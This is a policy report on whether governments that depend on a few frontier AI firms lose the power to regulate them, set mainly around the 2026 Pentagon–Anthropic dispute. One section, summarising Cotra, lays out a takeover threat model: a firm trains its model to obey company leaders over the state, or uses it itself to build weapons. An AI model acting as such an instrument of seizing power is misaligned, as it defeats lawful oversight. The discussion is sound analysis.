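# Does government dependence on a few AI firms weaken its power to regulate them?

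## Which AI firms governments rely on, and for what

A government depends on an AI supplier when it does public work with AI models that it neither owns nor could quickly replace. The supplier is usually the firm that developed the model. In the United States, the military, the intelligence agencies and many civilian offices now use models from a handful of American companies, and most other governments that want the strongest models buy from the same few. These governments would also have to impose safety rules on the firms. People have long asked, in defence procurement, cloud computing and banking, whether a state loses some of its power over a company once it needs that company's product. The question became pressing for AI in 2026, when the US Defense Department broke with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

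### Why so few firms make the strongest models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise reports and sort intelligence, tasks that once needed separate programs. Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives as examples Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Grok, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). It counts only the United States and China as home to firms at this level.

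Few firms supply the most capable models mainly because of costs. Training a model is expensive, and the developer pays for it before it has any customers, while answering one more question with the finished model costs very little. If training costs F, each use costs c and customers use the model q times, the average cost per use is F/q + c. If, for illustration, training costs a billion dollars and each use costs one cent, the average cost is $1.01 at a billion uses and two cents at a hundred billion. A newcomer with few customers cannot get its average cost that low. Vipra and Korinek (2023) concluded from this, in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than several could. They expected one or a few producers. Scarce talent, data and computing power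 also favour concentration.

Anthropic's accounts fit the argument reasonably well. The company paid almost $9 billion for computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and had raised $141.1 billion since its founding, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. That computing bill was 55 percent of revenue, down from 201 percent a year earlier, according to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). This ratio would normally fall as a business spreads a large fixed cost over more customers. But the bill covers both developing models and running them, so it doesn't show how much each additional use costs.

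In 2023 a senior Google engineer argued in a leaked memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had any lasting advantage, because outsiders would catch up using openly published models. Vipra and Korinek agreed about models behind the frontier, where they expected fierce competition, but not about the frontier itself. A July 2026 test gives some idea of how far open models are behind the frontier. British and American government evaluators compared leading American models with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI. Anyone may download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so no supplier can later withdraw it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers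 would not get that performance.

Governments can therefore fall back on open-weight models if they accept lower quality, but Chinese models are hardly an option for the Pentagon. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, has called for an "American alternative", and the department has signed deals with the chipmaker Nvidia, which publishes its Nemotron models openly, and the startup Reflection AI. Reflection had not yet released a model when it signed, as TechSpot noted in *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*.

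### How governments buy access

Government agencies rely on AI firms most directly through contracts with developers. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each for "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of steps by itself. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the department did not specify the missions.

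More than a year later, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reported on more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses including warfighting, automated decisions, logistics and intelligence. These prototypes became the basis of the tools that now run on the department's classified networks. Biddle also found that the Pentagon expects the firms to help shape how the armed forces use the technology, a much larger role than selling a licence. Officials had heavily redacted many of the pages, and by September 2026 the only contract for classified deployment they had released was OpenAI's.

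The OpenAI papers show that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. A model refuses when it declines to do what a user asks, and developers train models to refuse dangerous requests as a safety measure. The military has an ordinary reason to want fewer refusals, since a model that will not discuss weapons is of little use to an army. But a safety regulator would want to know that refusals work, while a department of the same government was seeking fewer of them.

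In May 2026 the Pentagon widened the list by announcing agreements with Google, OpenAI, SpaceX, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use". It did not disclose the payments, and an official said that some of the eight had active contracts while others still awaited formal ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). Michael said that relying on one company would have been irresponsible, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026).

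The market is narrower than the list of eight firms suggests. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are on it largely because they supply the secure cloud environments in which models run, whether their own or other firms'. Cloud companies also sell other firms' models. Amazon and Google handled 47 percent of Anthropic's sales in 2025 and 48 percent in the first nine months of 2026, ITPro reported in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). An agency that changes its model may well stay on the same cloud and so still depend on that cloud's provider.

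Governments also acquire models built into other companies' software. The most important example is the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform that turns data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web into targeting recommendations. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 with Google as its main industrial partner. Google withdrew in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested, and the data-analytics firm Palantir took over. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, point out that taxpayers paid for Maven's development, yet Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the US military and its allies. Maven includes language models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Claude reached classified settings largely through it. A commander who uses Maven therefore relies on Palantir, the developer of whichever model it uses, and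 the cloud provider that hosts it.

US civilian agencies got their AI models for almost nothing. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the federal government's central purchasing agency, announced that agencies could have OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise or Anthropic's Claude for one dollar per agency for a year, under a programme called OneGov. Google followed at 47 cents per agency, and xAI at 42 cents for eighteen months. No firm earns back its costs at such prices. Presumably the firms expected staff to learn one tool, connect it to their files and build procedures around it. Each step raises the switching cost, meaning the money, time and lost performance involved in replacing a supplier. But an agency that can try four models for less than three dollars could also easily keep several in use, which would make it less dependent on any one supplier.

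Customers outside the United States rely on the same firms but have less control over them. NATO bought a version of Maven for its operational command in 2025. South Korea's government is backing an effort to develop models for the Korean market, and Reflection AI, an American company, is taking part. Woodward and Rogoyski class every country except the United States and China as a "dependent state", to varying degrees. Those two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power that developers use for frontier systems, and the cost of developing such systems multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a country starting today would face costs 8 to 43 times higher in three years.

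### Light use, and use that people would miss

A government depends on an AI firm when some of its work would stop or get noticeably worse if the firm's model suddenly became unavailable. A long list of contracts doesn't show this by itself.

Much government use of AI would survive the loss of a supplier. Someone who lost a drafting assistant would go back to drafting more slowly or switch to a rival's product. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed the AI inventories of eleven federal agencies. It found that their listed uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Within those totals, uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, rose from 32 to 282. However, the inventories count a meeting summariser and a fraud detector equally, and the Defense Department does not have to publish one. According to Albon, the military's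 everyday uses in 2025 ranged from technical support to finding files. The department says that soldiers, civilian staff and contractors using GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's official AI platform, cut "many tasks from months to days", but it gives no measurement.

Targeting is different because a team that has rebuilt its procedures around Maven, which commanders have used for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran, can't return to the old ones overnight. The analysts who once did the sorting by hand may have moved on. Some civilian work could be as sensitive. *Anthropic's Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes the founders telling prospective shareholders that the company works with the federal government, many state governments and US allies in "child services, social security administration, cybersecurity, and intelligence collection". The founders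 didn't specify the tasks. Claude may be summarising case files for a social worker or ranking which families she visits first, and citizens would feel the effect only in the second case if the government lost access.

The Pentagon's attempt to stop using Claude is the best evidence of how hard replacement is. By June 2026, about four months after the break, the department claimed to have moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models, Fortune (2026) reported. But it had strong reason to play down the difficulty while it was fighting the company, and a count of workflows gives a typing aid the same weight as a targeting tool. Toh and Mullins wrote in October that the military was still struggling to remove Claude from mission-critical systems, but they relied on reports from March, before the department made its claim. Both accounts could be true, in which case the department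 replaced Claude in its less critical workflows within four months and still depended on it for the more critical ones.

Private firms offer a rough comparison. Zapier, which sells automation software, polled 500 American executives, and 47 percent said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off service the next day. Zapier profits when customers worry about this, so the figure is probably too high. Even half that share would be high for a technology that most of these firms adopted within the past three years.

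### What each side's money is worth to the other

When a government is a large customer, its suppliers also depend on it. Lockheed Martin, the biggest American defence contractor, reported sales of $71.0 billion for 2024, and 73 percent of that, about $52 billion, came from the US government. Lockheed can't afford to stop selling to the government, even if it dislikes the government's demands.

Anthropic's government agreement has become much smaller relative to the company's revenue since it was signed. In July 2025, the agreement's $200 million ceiling equalled about a sixth of Anthropic's revenue from the previous six months. The company's sales for all of 2025 were $4.59 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. In November 2026 it filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the revised prospectus for its first public sale of shares, which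 reported $33.24 billion for the first nine months of the year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

| Company and period | Government money | Total revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | $200 million (contract ceiling) | $1.16 billion | 17% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $200 million (contract ceiling) | $4.59 billion | 4.4% |
| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | $200 million (contract ceiling) | $33.24 billion | 0.6% |
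| Lockheed Martin, 2024 | about $52 billion (actual sales) | $71.0 billion | 73% |

At its pace in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $200 million about every 26 hours. The table overstates the contract's weight by treating the full ceiling as if the Pentagon had spent it within each period, but it also leaves out everything else that governments buy from Anthropic. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that the company's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a federal court in 2026 that "hundreds of millions of dollars" of that year's revenue might be at risk from Defense Department work alone. Even nearly $1 billion, the most that phrase could mean, would be about 3 percent of nine months' revenue.

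The prospectus sets a looser limit on the combined share of all governments. No single customer accounted for more than 10 percent of revenue in those nine months, and the five largest made up about a quarter. Purchases that agencies make through Amazon, Google or Palantir may be counted in those companies' totals, so the true government share could be several times the Pentagon's. That share would still have to be many times larger to resemble Lockheed's. A $200 million contract is an even smaller share of revenue for Google, whose parent company earns hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

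So the government has little hold on these firms through its purchases. In economists' terms, they have a good outside option, a fallback if negotiations fail, which lets them demand more. But a state can put pressure on a firm in ways an ordinary customer can't. Rao also estimated that the government's actions against Anthropic could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", far more than the Pentagon itself spends with the company, because other customers might drop it too. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that government attitudes could damage its relations with commercial customers and partners (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). The government's share of sales alone therefore badly understates its leverage.

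### What a government could lose

In 2026 the US government bought from, regulated and promoted the same few AI companies. It bought from them chiefly through the Pentagon. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's two newest models, and later lifted the restrictions. The government also promoted the industry, with a declared aim of an "AI-first" military and a wish to see American open models beat Chinese ones. Officials who want a firm to sell them its best product and to stay ahead of China have reasons to regulate it lightly that a regulator with no other role would not have.

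That could cost a government in three ways, and it may suffer one without the others. They make three questions that apply to a rocket company, a cloud provider or a bank as well as to an AI developer:

- Does the government lose bargaining power? A supplier it can't replace may get better prices or looser conditions, and may be able to resist a rule by threatening to withdraw.
- Does it lose independence of judgement? A regulator that learns what a model can do mainly from the model's developer, or that borrows the developer's staff, may come to see the risks as the developer sees them.
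- Does it lose the willingness to regulate? Officials may have both the legal power and the knowledge to act, and still hold back because a fine, a ban or a delay would interrupt the government's own work.

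## How dependence could weaken a regulator, and why it might not

A government that buys from a firm and also regulates it can threaten to buy elsewhere as a customer, and to fine the firm or stop it from selling in the country as a regulator. Dependence clearly weakens the customer's threat, but its effect on the regulator's threats is less obvious, since a government can fine a company whose product it cannot replace.

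### When a threat to leave is credible

Suppose a government writes a safety rule and tells its AI supplier that it will stop buying if the firm breaks the rule. The firm will take this seriously only if it expects the government to go through with it, and the government will do so only if enforcing the rule is worth more than leaving costs. Part of that cost recurs every year, because the next-best supplier's model does less until the gap closes. The rest is the switching cost, which the government pays only once. The threat is therefore credible when

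B > (n × v) + S

where B is the benefit of enforcing the rule, v is the value lost each year with the next-best supplier, n is the number of years the loss lasts, and S is the switching cost.

Suppose a rule is worth 60 to a government, in any unit of money, but enforcing it could mean leaving the AI firm the government depends on. If the government would lose 10 a year for three years and pay 60 to switch, leaving costs 90, so it doesn't enforce the rule. If the switching cost falls to 15, leaving costs 45, so it enforces the rule. In the second case the government may never actually switch, because a firm that can see the government would leave has good reason to comply.

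Close competition between suppliers may not stop a government from giving way if switching is expensive. If a rival needs only six months to catch up, the government loses 5 instead of 30 from using a worse model. But with a switching cost of 60, its total loss is 65, and it still gives way. A government in that position gains more from making its systems easy to move than from finding another bidder.

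The formula simplifies by treating a government as a single decision-maker that bears all the consequences of dropping an AI firm. The office that writes a rule rarely bears them, and some departments would be affected far more than others. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that senior officials at the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, argued that finding weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Anthropic's Mythos model. The agency kept access to the model despite the government's ban on the company.

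The firm also compares the cost of obeying a rule with what it would lose by breaking it. Suppose it earns 1,000 a year, 6 of it from the government, which is roughly the proportion between the Pentagon's agreement and Anthropic's 2026 revenue. It won't obey a rule that costs 50 a year just to keep the government's account, but it will obey to keep the whole national market, worth say 500. The government's threat as a regulator is therefore much stronger than its threat as a buyer. A firm that loses the government's account may even gain other customers. Harris and Cho note in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that public adoption of Claude surged after the federal ban, although Anthropic's finance chief had feared losses in the billions.

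The firm could respond to a rule by refusing to serve the government. It would lose 6 and the government would lose 90, but the rule would still apply to everything the firm sold to the public. So this threat makes sense only if the firm expects officials to back down.

A government can avoid much of the problem by regulating the public market and exempting its own use, because it then no longer has to weigh what it would lose by leaving a supplier. This works reasonably well for rules about use, such as which customer requests a developer must refuse or log. It works badly for rules about training, because the government and the public often get versions of the same model. It also fails if the penalty is a lasting ban from the public market, since training costs so much that a developer could hardly keep a frontier model going on government sales alone. A military exemption also leaves out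 some of the uses in which a mistake could kill people.

### Hold-up, and what contracts can do about it

The switching cost is fixed in the formula, but a government's own investment raises it. An agency can choose among several bidders before signing, but once it has rebuilt its procedures around the winner, that firm can ask for more. Economists call this hold-up, meaning that one side uses the other's dependence to extract better terms.

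In *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) use a printing press to show how each side of a contract can exploit the other's dependence. A publisher leases the press for $5,500 a day. The owner spends $1,500 a day running it and $4,000 a day paying for the machine, so he just breaks even. The next-best customer would pay only $3,500. Once the owner has installed the press, the publisher can push the price down to just above $3,500, taking nearly $2,000 a day from him. But if the publisher needs to print a newspaper tonight and can't find another press, the owner can demand more than $5,500, perhaps by claiming that the machine keeps breaking down.

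Neither man needs a monopoly for this to happen. There may have been many presses and publishers when they signed. Oliver Williamson, whose earlier work Klein and colleagues credited, had called the problem "ex post small numbers opportunism", which means exploiting the fact that few alternatives remain after the deal. Klein and colleagues used it to explain why newspaper publishers usually own their presses while book publishers usually don't. A book publisher can tolerate delay and use a press anywhere in the country. By the same reasoning, a government has little to fear from the supplier of a drafting assistant and much more to fear from the supplier of a targeting system.

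The three standard remedies for hold-up are owning the asset, writing a detailed contract, and relying on the other side's wish for future business. Governments could come close to ownership by running open-weight models on their own machines. Toh and Mullins want the US government to go further and rebuild its own capacity to develop and maintain parts of its AI systems, starting with the data, though they accept that this would be inefficient at first. Contracts are cheaper but, as Klein and colleagues point out, even a clear contract may not prevent hold-up, because a customer who can't wait may give in before a court rules.

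Ronald Coase, whose work on the firm underlies the theory of hold-up, thought the danger exaggerated. Hold-up occurs when one party to a deal exploits the other's dependence on it to demand better terms. The usual example was General Motors' purchase of Fisher Body, which made its car bodies. *The holdup game* (2020) recounts that Coase considered hold-up as the reason for the purchase but rejected it, concluding that contracts were generally enough to prevent the problem. Klein replied that Coase's view of contracting was "too simplified". Coase's point has some force for AI, because a developer that cut off one government in the middle of a contract would alarm its other large customers.

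Prices so far show little sign of hold-up. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that Anthropic's nominal one-dollar offer to US agencies was due to expire at the end of October 2026, and that a new agreement charges them by use, at a 40 percent discount and with no minimum spending. The price has risen now that staff have learned the tool, as the theory predicts, but prices rise at the end of any introductory offer. The discount and the lack of a spending commitment give little reason to think the agencies are locked in.

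### The privileged position of business

Firms can also influence governments that buy nothing from them. Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a "privileged position" in market democracies. Governments need growth and jobs, but private owners decide whether to invest. Officials therefore try to keep owners content, even when no one lobbies them. Political scientists call this influence structural power.

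Companies had usually been seen as one interest group among many, alongside unions and churches. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought Lindblom had shown that companies were not equal to the other groups. Critics answered that he exaggerated the importance of investment decisions and underestimated the ways politicians can steer them. Later work treats structural power as conditional. *Structural Power and Public Policy*, by Bernhagen and Bräuninger, finds that in a mathematical model of lobbying, elected politicians sometimes change their promises to suit business and sometimes keep them against its wishes.

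AI firms have tried to use this kind of power. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a May 2023 Reuters report that OpenAI might leave the European Union if its AI rules were too strict. The EU adopted its AI Act the next year, and OpenAI still sells there. Leaving such a large market was probably never in OpenAI's interest.

### Markets that a government works through

The political economist Benjamin Braun described a kind of influence closer to the case of AI. The sociologist Michael Mann had used "infrastructural power" for a state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions, for example through postal and transport systems. Braun explained in an interview with The Syllabus that he reversed the term, using it for the power a private industry gains over a state that carries out its tasks through that industry.

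His example is the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the euro area largely through repos. In a repo, one party sells securities for cash and promises to buy them back at a slightly higher price, which is in effect a short, secured loan. The ECB lends to banks through repos, and the banks then lend the money to one another in their own repo market. If that market worked badly, the ECB would have less control over interest rates.

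In 2011 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a tax on financial transactions. A 2013 version, supported by eleven countries, would have taxed repos at 0.1 percent. A bank that renewed a one-day repo loan every working day would have paid the tax about 250 times a year, or roughly 25 percent of the sum borrowed. The Commission wanted to include repos because it thought they contributed to instability. Lobbyists themselves said the Commission had shut them out while drafting the proposal.

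*Central banking and the infrastructural power of finance* (Braun, 2018) shows from official documents and 14 interviews that the ECB sided with the banks. Jean-Claude Trichet, then its president, had questioned the tax even before the Commission proposed it. In 2013 members of the ECB's board argued publicly that taxing repos could interfere with monetary policy, and ECB representatives raised the same objection in meetings with the Commission and national governments. By the end of 2016 the finance ministers of the ten countries still taking part had agreed to exempt repos. They also exempted bonds and derivatives linked to government debt, after finance ministries worried that the tax would raise their own borrowing costs. The plan now left out the parts of the market that governments and the ECB used themselves and taxed the rest, but by September 2017 the ministers had still not approved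 even this weaker tax.

Braun admits that he has no definite proof. The ECB may have opposed the tax simply because its economists believed that busy markets are good for everyone. His best evidence is that the Commission and the ECB wanted much the same things, growth and financial stability, and still took opposite sides. The Commission governs by writing rules, so a smaller repo market wouldn't have impaired its work. Lindblom's theory doesn't easily explain this split, because fear for the economy should have affected both institutions alike.

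But the ECB also imposed a rule that banks disliked. Banks were borrowing from it against asset-backed securities, which are bundles of loans, such as mortgages, sold to investors. When Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, its German subsidiary left the ECB holding €8.5 billion of collateral, mostly asset-backed securities. The ECB couldn't tell what these were worth, so it demanded data on every underlying loan. Issuers objected to the cost and the loss of confidentiality, and one of Braun's interviewees recalled "very strong pushback". The ECB won because the banks needed its money. Asset-backed securities made up 24 percent of the collateral they had pledged, more than any other type of asset.

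In the following years the ECB accepted lower-rated securities of this type, bought some itself and urged regulators to treat them more gently. Braun concludes that the industry gained overall. The ECB was strict about information it needed to do its own job but lenient about rules that would have shrunk a market it relied on. A military that depends on AI models might behave the same way. It would probably insist that they be reliable and secure but oppose safety rules that made them less useful to it.

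### How regulatory capture differs

Hold-up, structural power and infrastructural power have different causes from regulatory capture, though people often use that term for all of them. Capture means that lobbying, shared staff or borrowed expertise lead a regulator to serve the industry it oversees. Each of the four could work against a rule that makes developers wait three months for independent tests before they release a model. With hold-up, a supplier hints that the government's own service may suffer if the rule goes ahead. With structural power, ministers drop the rule because they fear investment will go abroad, even though nobody has threatened them. With infrastructural power, the defence ministry objects because it wants the new model now. With capture, the regulator's own staff, some of whom used to work for the developers, sincerely believe the tests are unnecessary.

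Capture and dependence also need different remedies. A ban on moving straight from regulator to industry, or a budget for independent experts, might prevent capture. Neither would stop a defence ministry from wanting to keep its model, and an honest, well-informed regulator could still lose an argument with that ministry within government.

### Why a dependent government may still regulate well

A large customer learns things that a regulator needs to know. It sees how a model behaves in daily work and can ask for information as a condition of buying, as the ECB did with its loan data. Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender* quotes contract wording under which AI companies forecast the risks of future models for the Pentagon, so that new abilities don't take it by surprise. A civilian regulator might struggle to get such forecasts. But the knowledge may stay within the military, and the firms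 write the forecasts themselves. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) points out that a state without its own technical staff can have full legal authority and still be unable to check the systems it uses in health care or policing.

The small number of firms makes governments dependent, but it also makes supervision easier. Ball (2025) writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the law can keep track of the companies building the most capable models "without a massive near-term boost in state capacity", because there are so few of them. A regulator with a few dozen good inspectors could cover them all. Ball doesn't favour a central regulator, though, because he thinks it would adapt too slowly. He proposes that private bodies, under government oversight, certify developers, who would get some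 protection from lawsuits in return.

States can also do things that no customer can. They can compel testimony, prosecute executives, restrict exports and, in extreme cases, take over a company. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, points to American export controls on advanced chips, which limit who can train a frontier model. He also shows how quickly such power can lapse. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended its controls to the weights of some advanced models, the numbers produced by training that make a model work. The next administration declined to enforce the wider rule that included these controls. Meanwhile, the companies still decided what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. Even a takeover has limits, because a government could seize the computers and the weights but couldn't make the researchers stay and build the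 next model.

Dependence can also give governments a reason to regulate. After 2008 they tightened the rules for the banks they had just rescued, and some financial regulators can now supervise critical third parties, the technology suppliers on which many banks rely. Something similar could happen with AI if a failure or sudden withdrawal showed ministers how much of their own work depended on it. The resulting rules would be stricter, but they might aim to keep models available rather than safe. Those aims could conflict in an emergency, because making a dangerous model safe might mean switching it off.

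### What AI could change

Most of these arguments assume that a government could replace its supplier at some price. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, asks what happens if it can't. She accepts that the leading companies are close today, since ChatGPT and Claude are "fairly interchangeable" and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the past couple of years. But if AI systems come to do most AI research, she argues, progress could speed up so much that a lead of a few months becomes an enormous gap in ability. People might then have to rely entirely on the leader's AI to protect themselves from crime, fraud and attacks that involve the same AI.

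In the formula, v would become so large that no rule could be worth losing the firm. The regulator's stronger threat might fail too, since barring the firm from the market would leave the country undefended. If the firm trained its model to obey the company's leaders, the police and the army would depend on a system that obeyed those leaders instead of the government. The firm might also sell nothing and use the model itself, perhaps to develop weapons.

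Cotra's remedies are forms of regulation that dependence would justify. She would require companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. An outside body would have to check compliance with both requirements. She is wary of the more obvious remedy, keeping several companies level, because a tighter race leaves each of them less time to make its systems safe.

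This argument depends on the rapid speed-up. Without it, her account of today's market supports the view that dependence need not weaken a regulator, since close rivals make each firm easier to replace. One reader, Linch, replied that governments would more likely nationalise AI companies, partly or fully, and so control which models were released and what they were trained to do. That would solve the problem of a state that can't regulate its supplier, but it would leave nobody outside the government to regulate the government's use of AI.

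Countries that import their models are already in a weaker position. If a firm earns 1,000 worldwide but only 20 in one country, it may leave that country rather than spend 50 changing its product everywhere. Woodward and Rogoyski add that such countries need the goodwill of a foreign government as well as a foreign firm, since either can cut them off. These countries could lose access to the best models for defence while attackers still had ones nearly as good.

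Abiri gives a different reason for weak rules, the race with China. He argues that since 2022 many governments have come to believe they must give up safety oversight to stay ahead, a belief he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He thinks it is mistaken, partly because leads are short-lived. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. If he is right about the motive, a government that bought no AI might regulate just as lightly. The effects of dependence and the race are hard to separate in the United States, where the Pentagon wants AI largely because of China.

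### What one would expect to see

If dependence weakens regulation, the effect should be strongest where a supplier is hardest to replace. This report can look for that pattern when answering each of the three questions.

| | If dependence weakens regulation | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining power | Firms that are hard to replace get better terms than others. Officials soften a rule after a firm hints that it may withdraw. | Governments drop or penalise important suppliers, and suppliers accept conditions they dislike. |
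| Independence of judgement | Regulators rely on the developers' own tests. Departments that use a model argue against rules for it. | Officials use their access as customers to run their own tests, and act on results the firm dislikes. |
| Willingness to regulate | Governments exempt their own use, delay enforcement, and go easier on the firms they rely on most. | Penalties are as heavy for big suppliers as for similar firms that sell the government nothing, and rules tighten as use grows. |

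A weak rule doesn't by itself show that dependence weakened the regulator, because governments also hold back out of ignorance, belief in free markets or fear of China. Comparisons are more useful. If a government treats a major supplier more gently than a similar firm it doesn't buy from, or becomes gentler after it starts buying, the race with China can't easily explain the difference. A lack of open conflict is also hard to interpret, since a firm may obey because the threat of enforcement is credible, or officials may never have proposed a rule because they knew they couldn't enforce it.

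Harsh treatment of a supplier can also be misleading evidence of how a government would regulate. A government that drops a supplier shows that it can cope without it, or thinks it can. But if it dropped the supplier because the firm's own safety limits got in its way, that is no evidence that it would impose such limits on any firm.

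## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its last limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic refused. The government then barred the company from military contracts, although the armed forces kept using Claude in their war with Iran. The dispute was over a contract, not a safety law, and Anthropic had set the limits itself.

### How the dispute unfolded

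American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national-security work, since March 2025. The fullest account of the terms is in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's judgment in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. The military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and to carry out cyberattacks, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. These two limits were only written terms, because Anthropic could neither see what the military asked Claude to do nor enforce the limits by technical means. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance with the limits in place.

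In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on GenAI.mil and told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum telling officials to put "any lawful use" into every department contract for AI services.

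Amodei gave a separate reason for each exception. He thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to fight without human control, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not foreseen AI. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* noted that the Pentagon is already allowed to collect personal information such as social media posts and gun-carrying permits. AI could use this information to monitor millions of people. Better models might one day remove the objection about reliability while strengthening the one about surveillance.

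A raid six days before the memorandum had already made officials suspicious of Anthropic. On 3 January American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, with help from Claude, which they used through Palantir's software. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior official said that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir whether Claude took part, in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied this, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Michael still took the question as a warning. According to *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), Michael wondered what would happen if the software failed or refused a request in the next such fight. He told Hegseth about his concern, and the department's leaders realised that they were "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

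Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise, the Pentagon would either formally designate it a supply-chain risk, which would bar its products from government contracts, or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to take on work for national defence. The Pentagon was therefore threatening to treat Claude as either a danger to the military or a necessity.

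Amodei answered on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. In a social media post at 3:47 the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban covered Amazon and Google, which sell to the military and also sell Anthropic's technology.

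Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum afterwards, on Monday 2 March. On 3 March Hegseth signed the designation under two laws, a 2010 statute that covers only the Pentagon's purchasing (10 U.S.C. § 3252) and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract they were still negotiating and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days.

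Civilian agencies obeyed quickly. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its shared AI service the same day, and the Treasury removed it within a week. The health department told staff on 2 March to work out what depended on Claude and what might replace it, which suggests that nobody there had done so before the ban.

### What replacing Claude involved

Claude was the only model on the military's classified networks when the dispute came to a head. Shortly before the February meeting, a defence official told Axios that the department was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now" (*Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*).

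After the removal order, Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors about its effects, in a report carried by Air Force Times. One official said staff were obeying because nobody wanted to end a career over it. Some were searching large datasets by hand in Excel, a job Claude had done before. Programmers had lost Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. Palantir would have to replace Claude in Maven, the military's targeting platform, and rebuild parts of the platform, because its developers had used Claude Code to build many of the prompts and workflows. Others were removing Claude as slowly as they could. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to drag out the work, hoping the two sides would settle before the deadline.

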